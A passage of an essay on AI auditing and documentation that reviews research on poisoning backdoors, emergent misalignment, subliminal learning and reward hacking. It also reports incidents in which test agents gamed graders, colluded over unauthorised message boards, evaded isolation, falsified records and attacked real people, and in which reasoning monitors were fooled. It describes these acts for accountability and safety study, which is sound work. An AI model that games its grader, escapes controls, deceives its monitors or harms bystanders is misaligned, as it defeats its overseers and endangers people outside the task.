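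Aviation offers a partial solution. Americans who sue over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, though they can use its factual reports. Pilots can also report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA programme and usually avoid a penalty. A similar safe harbour for AI could keep an auditor's opinions and a company's candid analysis of an incident out of court, while leaving datasheets, test results and logs available to both sides. Injured people could still sue, although some would be unable to use a document that would have helped them.

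Granting immunity to any company that passes an audit would be riskier. People harmed by an approved system would have no remedy, and companies would look for the most lenient auditor. Outside researchers need protection from the companies themselves. In 2024, Longpre and others asked AI developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith.

Mitchell proposes confidential access, which would let an auditor examine a corpus or an incident log without disclosing it to competitors or to every potential plaintiff. Participation would have to be compulsory, because companies with a lot to hide have little reason to volunteer. The auditor would not need the power to fine companies. Bovens points out that ombudsmen often have no such power and rely on parliaments to act on their findings. An AI auditor would similarly need the right to report a serious danger to a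 regulator, regardless of any confidentiality agreement.

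## Harmful behaviour that inspecting the data does not reveal

An auditor with full access to a corpus could still fail to foresee how training on it would affect a model. In several experiments, the training data clearly caused harmful behaviour, as Bender and colleagues would expect, but reading the data or an honest datasheet would have given little warning of it.

### Poisoned documents

Poisoning a corpus means adding documents that will make a model misbehave. One aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. That would have made the largest models fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could supply.

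In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training documents that are poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice as much text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total, and compared each model's output with and without the trigger.

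Poisoning the training data worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was already enough to make the text noticeably garbled. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. When Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

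If the largest corpus had documents as long as C4's, it would contain about 600 million of them, and a random sample of 10,000 would have a 0.4% chance of including at least one of the 250.

The datasheet question closest to covering attacks is about "errors, sources of noise, or redundancies". A maker who does not know about an attack will honestly answer that there are none to report. The question about whether the dataset relies on external resources such as links is more useful, because a "yes" warns users that linked pages can change after the makers have checked them. The hashes that LAION stored in 2023 protect against such changes, but not against a page that was malicious from the start.

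It is less clear how much danger these backdoors pose to people who use a finished chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a filter for low-quality text might catch documents that contain it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, or whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

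### Insecure code and praise for dictators

Poisoned documents are hard to find, but a competent reader can see what is wrong with the training examples that cause emergent misalignment. Surprisingly, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests, all with undisclosed security flaws. They discovered that the model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things other than code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) says the team had picked the eight because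 they produced interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore the fairer estimate.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it either. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and it also mattered whether the insecure code went against what the user wanted.

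A datasheet could accurately describe both versions as "6,000 programming requests with insecure solutions", although one was far more harmful than the other. The datasheet question most likely to prompt a warning is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Before 2025, a careful maker would have warned people not to train a coding assistant on the data, because the assistant would write insecure code, but nobody would have thought to warn that the model might also praise dictators. A well-informed maker could give that warning today, so a datasheet can pass on such a discovery, but somebody first had to discover the effect by training a model.

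An accident is more likely to come from a dataset whose makers do not realise that its answers are bad. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

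Spot checks would easily reveal error rates that high if the checker knew enough medicine or programming. Software can help too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a safety classifier separated good advice from bad almost perfectly. An honest answer to the question about errors would therefore be more useful here than with poisoning. Wang and colleagues tested only certain mixtures, so smaller shares of bad data may not be safe.

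### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning a model on bad advice leads to other bad behaviour because the model learned during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. On their account, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write as one of those characters would, because that makes the bad answers more probable. The model then takes on the character's other habits too.

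Researchers studied GPT-4o and fine-tuned versions of it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into millions of features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of similar features in four open models. Because the models' training data are not public, they used a substitute corpus, ranking a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model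 had written from the same material did. A curator who judged documents only by subject would have treated the two sets alike.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, the model treats bad answers as evidence about what sort of author is speaking, and changes its picture of that author everywhere. In the second, the parameter changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of directions in the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. This favours the first explanation, but the blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being fine-tuned on, so there was less that could spread to other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*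 (2026) describes a further argument that training can produce broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task.

Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, running each experiment twice and comparing insecure code with secure code. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast with the security course in a 14-billion-parameter model, where misalignment rates were 1.8–5.2% after training on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose.

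The measurements also depend on how the tests are set up and scored. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate can shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The effect is well established for GPT-4o, but there is no single rate to put in a datasheet as a warning.

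Developers who test for emergent misalignment can often avoid or reverse it. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned, stopping training earlier would have prevented the misalignment while preserving at least 90% of what the model learned about the task. Wang and colleagues reversed almost all of the misalignment in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. Both remedies take much less work than inspecting every training example.

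### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This practice, called distillation, can give the student traits the developers did not intend. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the text has no visible connection to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment as follows.

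1. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as pandas, and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They threw away any reply that was not a properly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the new model for its favourite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control model, which they had fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

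In many cases, the student named the teacher's animal more often than the control did. The largest effects involved politicians. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers and the student named him in about 78%. But the Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect.

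Cloud and colleagues passed misalignment from teacher to student models, as well as harmless preferences for particular animals, and they used code and written reasoning in addition to numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

Reading the number lists would not have revealed the teacher's preference for pandas. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell this teacher's lists from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

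Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student sharing a starting point. If the student begins as a copy of the model the teacher was made from, training it to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move its parameters towards the teacher's. If they are right, the trait should not pass between unrelated models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

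Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions to the rule in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Transfer also occurred between models that differed in their starting parameters, training data, size and architecture, though it was usually much weaker. Among students whose preference for the animal was higher than any control's, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model. It was 0.8 points when the two differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data. Most of these experiments used models with only 160 million parameters.

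Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and needs less compute. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, and in 13% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer when they fine-tuned every parameter, though in a far smaller model. Subliminal learning therefore seems fragile but hard for a developer to rule out.

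A datasheet could accurately describe a dataset's contents as "10,000 lists of numbers from 0 to 999", and this would reassure the reader. The datasheet's question about how the makers acquired the data is more useful. If they answer that a Qwen model generated the lists, anyone who plans to fine-tune another copy of that model has a reason to be careful.

Even so, naming the model is not enough, because the control numbers came from the same Qwen model with only the instruction changed. A useful answer would include that instruction and any fine-tuning of the teacher. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teacher's training documents expressed the preference. They conclude that one has to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. Few people who generate data with a commercial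 chatbot could examine its training data.

### Adding security and synthetic data to datasheets

Datasheets have no section on security. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes four additions:

- whether the dataset's purpose makes an attack more likely
- whether the makers took measures against attacks
- whether there is a list of known attacks on the dataset
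- whether the makers will issue security updates.

The last two seem the most valuable. If someone discovers poisoned documents in a popular corpus, its users need to know which versions contain them, and they can look this up in a list of attacks. But an update cannot recall old copies, as LAION found with the abuse images in its dataset, and it does nothing for models already trained. The question about measures against attacks would be more useful if it asked what the makers had searched for and what they had found, since a plain "yes" may only mean that they ran a spam filter.

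Appel acknowledges that answers to the new questions could help attackers, that dataset makers may not have the information, and that many will skip the new questions as they do the old ones. Nobody has yet tested whether the additions make datasets safer. In one set of interviews that Appel cites, 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common types of attack on machine-learning systems, including poisoning.

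The European template already covers the names of any commercially available models used to generate synthetic data. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that developers should also report each model's exact version, its system prompt, any fine-tuning and the rules they used to filter its output. A company could record these details automatically by saving the settings each time it generates data.

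Even a thorough record of this kind would miss some distillation. Tang and colleagues tested one method in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. Preferences still passed from the teacher to the student. The training text was ordinary web text and the student's own continuations of it, so someone writing a datasheet for that text would have no reason to mention the teacher. The teacher's identity should therefore go in the student's model card.

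### Tracing behaviour back to the data

If reading the data does not reveal a problem, developers can work backwards from the model's behaviour. The simplest tools search the training data for text that matches the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for word-for-word matches, so small changes can defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it did poorly on stretches of code longer than 15 tokens once the variables were renamed. This kind of search would also be little use for emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, because a file of insecure code contains no recommendation to commit a crime, and a list of numbers does not contain the word "panda".

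Data attribution looks for causes instead of matching words. The ideal test of a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. For C4 that would take 365 million training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the result with an influence function, which for a training example z is

$$I(z)=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the example. The two gradients, marked ∇, measure how φ and ℓ(z) would change if the parameters moved slightly. H measures how sharply the training loss curves around the current parameters, which determines how far one example can move them. If I(z) is positive, giving the example more weight in training should make the behaviour more common.

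H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with seven billion parameters it would have about 49 quintillion entries. Practical methods approximate H or leave it out. The formula also assumes that models are trained until the loss stops falling, but *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that developers rarely do this. Software has improved, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes running attribution on a seven-billion-parameter model within its normal training software, though more accurate settings take longer. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), tests still conflict on whether attribution methods find relevant documents better than an ordinary keyword search.

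Paulo and colleagues applied attribution to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores and training again reduced this to about 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore helped distinguish more harmful examples from less harmful ones, but deleting the worst examples helped little because nearly all of the examples could cause misalignment. Training on a random 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set.

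Results for subliminal learning vary even more. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on three models, with three animals per model. The best attribution method worked well in a Qwen model with a preference for dogs, where training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens produced the whole effect. For elephants the same method was much less reliable, and on an OLMo model, scores for whole lists of numbers were mostly useless.

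A different technique usually worked better. It finds the tokens where teacher models with different favourite animals would have written different numbers, and excludes those tokens from training. But it requires other teachers for comparison, and a developer who downloads a suspicious dataset will not have them.

All of these methods start from an observed behaviour, so investigators cannot use them to find a backdoor if nobody knows its trigger. Most also require access to the training data and the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use them on the leading commercial systems.

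Some newer methods examine the trained model instead of its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the changes in a student model's parameters with directions that represent particular words to identify traits the student has acquired. Wang and colleagues found that the feature linked to villainous characters became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although their ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. They caution that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

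## Risks from training by reward and from agents

Poisoned documents, insecure code and lists of numbers exist as files before training begins, so an auditor can at least open them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text that shapes it during training, and the grader that scores this text (a program, a person or another model) sometimes rewards behaviour the developer never wanted.

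### How a model learns to game its grader

Reward hacking happens when a model raises a proxy reward through shortcuts instead of solving the intended task (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). The reward is a proxy because developers can rarely measure exactly what they want. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same few targets as they reappeared, and it never finished the race.

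Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming with what *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls outcome-based checkers, which score the result and not the method. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that gives the day of the week for any date. The grader tests the program on 4 July 1976 (a Sunday), 1 January 2000 (a Saturday) and 29 February 2024 (a Thursday), and the model can read these dates in the test file. A real solution counts days and allows for leap years. But a program that answers "Sunday" for the first date, "Saturday" for the second and "Thursday" for everything else also gets full marks, even though it is wrong for six out of seven other dates.

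At first the model uses this shortcut in 2% of its attempts. In the other 98% it tries to solve the problem, and 30% of those attempts pass. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the developer keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to write more like them. The shortcut's share of the next round then equals its share of the passing attempts in this one. If $g_k$ is the shortcut's share in round k and s is the pass rate of real attempts,

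$$g_{k+1}=\frac{g_k}{g_k+s(1-g_k)}$$

When s is 0.3, the shortcut's share grows over five rounds from 2% to 6%, 18%, 43%, 72% and then 89%. The developer sees the pass rate rise from 31% to 93%, while the share of programs that actually work falls from 29% to 3%.

This calculation assumes that the model's real attempts don't improve. If real attempts always passed, the shortcut would have no advantage and its share would stay at 2%. On an impossible task, real attempts never pass (s = 0), so after one round of training the model uses only the shortcut.

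A datasheet could truthfully describe the tasks as "programming problems with three tests each", and a reader would find no bad example among them. The pretraining corpus probably does contain programs like the shortcut, since programmers post them as jokes. Those programs may account for the first 2%, but the increase after that came from the reward.

The developer could fix this grader by testing each program on 1,000 hidden dates. Grading is much harder to fix when a person judges a long report, because there is no hidden list of right answers. Deng and colleagues tried the more general approach of restricting the directions in which training can change a model's parameters. This delayed the shortcuts in their experiments on mathematical reasoning.

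### From gaming to other misconduct

A model that stores test answers might do nothing worse than write bad programs, but the larger worry is that it will also learn to behave badly in other tasks, as models did when researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers, without having to write any for it to copy. But they designed their grader to reward bad answers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that happen to find a flaw in a grader meant to reward good ones.

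*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reward hacking is no longer a collection of separate bugs, because large models can reason about how others will evaluate them. Cheating is common. On 21 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A week later, it discovered that agents in one such test had been targeting real people.

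### The break-in at Hugging Face

That same month, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how that isolation failed. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

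About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The reasoning they wrote as they worked suggests that their main purpose was to find out how the test's grader operated.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that began looking for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to compute the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper about the test, and they expected the grader to check the record of their work and reject improperly obtained strings. They hoped that Hugging Face's private data would contain clues about how to fool the grader. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the strings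 they already had.

Agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified. As far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were all small trials. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deceptive.

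The agents' interest in the grader seems to come from training by reward. This is an inference, because the events happened during a test, when scores do not change a model, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher did mention that the agents had been trained in some cases to collaborate with other agents.

A perfect datasheet for the pretraining corpus would probably have changed nothing. It would have recorded that the corpus contained material on computer security, which OpenAI would already have known. A datasheet for ExploitGym could have been much more useful. Datasheets include a standard question about errors in the data, and the answer could have recorded that a third of the test's tasks were impossible. OpenAI could then have removed those tasks, or told the agents that they could report a task as impossible and stop.

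On 4 July, agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, wiped the messages agents had left for one another, and fixed a flaw that had given them administrator access. It approved a restart on 7 July, and a day later agents were exchanging messages again. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The restart was also an opportunity for accountability, because an auditor with the power to delay it might have asked what would stop agents from building another message board.

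Afterwards, the investigators received over a thousand transcripts and substantial help from OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI agreed to only seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed some details of how it had trained the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. METR acknowledged that it had considered the risk that its report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This was partial accountability by Bovens's definition, because OpenAI explained some of its conduct to a forum that could not demand further answers or impose consequences. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may force it to give further answers and face consequences.

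### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI's incident involved fewer agents, and investigators have examined it more closely. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected.

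In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

During the exercise, the model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". One explanation was therefore that it had mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without any connection to the internet:

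1. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code, and had the model's earlier work condensed into a summary, as happens routinely in long tasks.
2. They edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary, with a simulator supplying realistic responses to its actions.
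4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. After the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

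Six of the seven models they tested this way frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. It may have done well partly because it recognised more often that it might be in a test, so its behaviour elsewhere is uncertain. The wording of the question also mattered. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

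Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' reasoning, which explicitly considered harm in 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model. Mythos 5's reasoning often included arguments that the maintainer was simulated, many of them invalid. One was that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, and they call this "motivated reasoning". They suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need detailed information about the training to find out.

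No plausible datasheet would have let readers predict any of this. Worse, a document that reported Mythos 5's answers to questions about right and wrong would have falsely reassured them, because the model could give the correct answer and attack anyway.

The people running the exercise had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and watched the runs only through general security monitoring. They had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Mistakes in some task prompts led the agent to conclude that there was no permitted solution, although in other runs it had the instructions it needed and still misbehaved. UK AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its finding that agents cheated in all its hacking tests was a reason to revisit it.

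UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. It notified the people affected and published an account of its mistakes. It is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. None of these measures requires an explanation of the model's behaviour. UK AISI writes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

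### Looking for the cause in the training records

Anthropic has the training records that Järviniemi and colleagues lacked, and it searched them after four other incidents. In each, a Claude model under test had been told it had no internet access, but it reached real systems because a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

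Anthropic searched its training data and models as far back as the Claude 4 series for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared in the reinforcement learning records but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging the behaviour. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced it. Anthropic was investigating itself, but it had more access than any outsider and a strong interest in finding something it could fix. A complete public record of the training might therefore not have enabled anyone else to trace the behaviour.

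Tests before release had not revealed the problem either. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The company also checked whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they too accepted its argument that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

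METR will investigate the four incidents on better terms than it had at OpenAI, with at least eight weeks and permission for Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to go further than this, with independent researchers examining whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. They could do this only if the developer had kept a record of each run, its tasks and its graders.

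### Reward Reports and system cards

A format for part of that record has existed since 2022. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argued that documenting datasets is not enough for systems that learn from feedback, because they generate new data and change the data they later receive. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents reward reports, which cover what the developer is optimising, as a companion to datasheets and model cards.

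A Reward Report has six sections. The developer of the day-of-the-week program might fill them in as follows.

| Section | Some of what it asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when does this reward apply? | The coding-assistant team, from 3 March |
| Optimisation intent | What counts towards the reward? What else will the developer watch? What reward hacking has occurred in this field? | Passing three tests. The team also watches the pass rate on 1,000 hidden dates. Models have stored test answers before |
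| Institutional interface | Whom does the system affect, and can they contest its decisions? | Customers who run the code. They can report errors |
| Implementation | How does the developer calculate the reward, and what can the system observe? | One point for a pass and none for a fail. The model can read the three tests |
| Evaluation | How far do tests before release predict behaviour in use? | Well for dates; unknown for larger programs |
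| System maintenance | What will prompt a new report, and what has changed since the last one? | A gap of five points between the two pass rates |

The second and last rows would be the most useful. In the worked example, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates is 2 points at the start, 6 after one round and 43 after three. A team that had committed to act at a gap of 5 points would have stopped after the first round. Gilbert and colleagues regard the log of changes as the main difference from other documents, because a developer has to revisit its earlier assumptions and say which ones failed.

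Their main example was BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot from August 2022 that collected feedback from its users. Working with its designers, they wrote questions that the chatbot's existing model card left open, including what outputs would make Meta take it offline and who could veto its public operation. The examples show that developers can fill in the form, but not that doing so prevents harm. A developer can also list only the failures it knows about.

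Reward Reports should be easier to complete than datasheets for web crawls, because a developer builds or buys every grader it uses and can document each one at the time. There may be many graders, though, and a company that kept no notes will have a new kind of documentation debt.

Instead, the leading companies mostly publish system cards, long reports released with new models that cover safeguards and tests of the models' abilities and conduct. These can provide useful warnings. Anthropic's cards had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, such as a model that took part in price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. Readers could have learned from them that the problem existed, but not how severe it could become. Anthropic now plans to regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour beyond those in the cards.

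System cards generally describe the finished model in far more detail than the rewards used to train it. The law requires developers to publish little more. California's AB 2013 does not clearly cover graders, and the state's SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not their training tasks. European law does require providers to state what they designed the model to optimise for, which is the central question of a Reward Report, but in technical documentation kept for the AI Office rather than published.

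### Whether human responsibility is enough

People at OpenAI decided how many agents to launch, what to reward in training and when to restart, and people at UK AISI opened the internet connection. On one reading of these incidents, those decisions settle who is to blame, and talk of rebellious or scheming agents draws attention away from the people who made them.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) support a practical version of this view in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that policymakers overlook this problem when they debate whether systems are ethical or share human values. Treating a failure as a malfunction makes ordinary remedies easier to apply. On this approach, an agent that attacks bystanders during an exercise is a faulty product, and its maker should repair it before selling it, whether or not it intended the attack.

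A correction by Anthropic gives reason to be suspicious of claims about what models think. In July, the company said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Anthropic would have avoided the mistake by following Bender and Inie's advice to describe what people did with a system.

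The functionality argument only partly fits the July incidents, though. It concerns systems that fail to do what their sellers promise, whereas these agents were alarmingly good at hacking. They would have satisfied a customer who checked only whether they could find flaws in software.

On the other reading, knowing who is responsible for a system does not tell anyone what it will do. UK AISI accepted responsibility for its tests and employed specialists to run them, yet it still encountered more severe behaviour than it had anticipated. Penalties encourage care, but they come after the harm, which is too late for the irreversible harm that the signatories of the 2023 pause letter feared.

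Someone who holds the first view can reply that people can limit what a system can reach without predicting what it will do. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it is surely right. But isolation is less reassuring as a general policy. OpenAI also intended to isolate its agents, and they got around the restrictions. Outside the laboratory, a coding agent is useful because it can download software, run programs and send its work to other people, so a customer who cuts off that access loses much of what they paid for.

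The two sides need not disagree so much about language. "This agent tends to look for ways around its grader" is a prediction, and it doesn't change who is responsible. Under an old common-law rule, an owner who knows that his dog bites is liable for the next bite even if he was careful. Similarly, a developer that has seen its model take harmful actions in 30% of simulated incidents bears more responsibility if it releases the model without adequate safeguards.

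Blame cannot undo irreversible harm, so someone still needs the authority to say no beforehand. When the agents' first message board was discovered in early July, it was OpenAI's decision to restart them.
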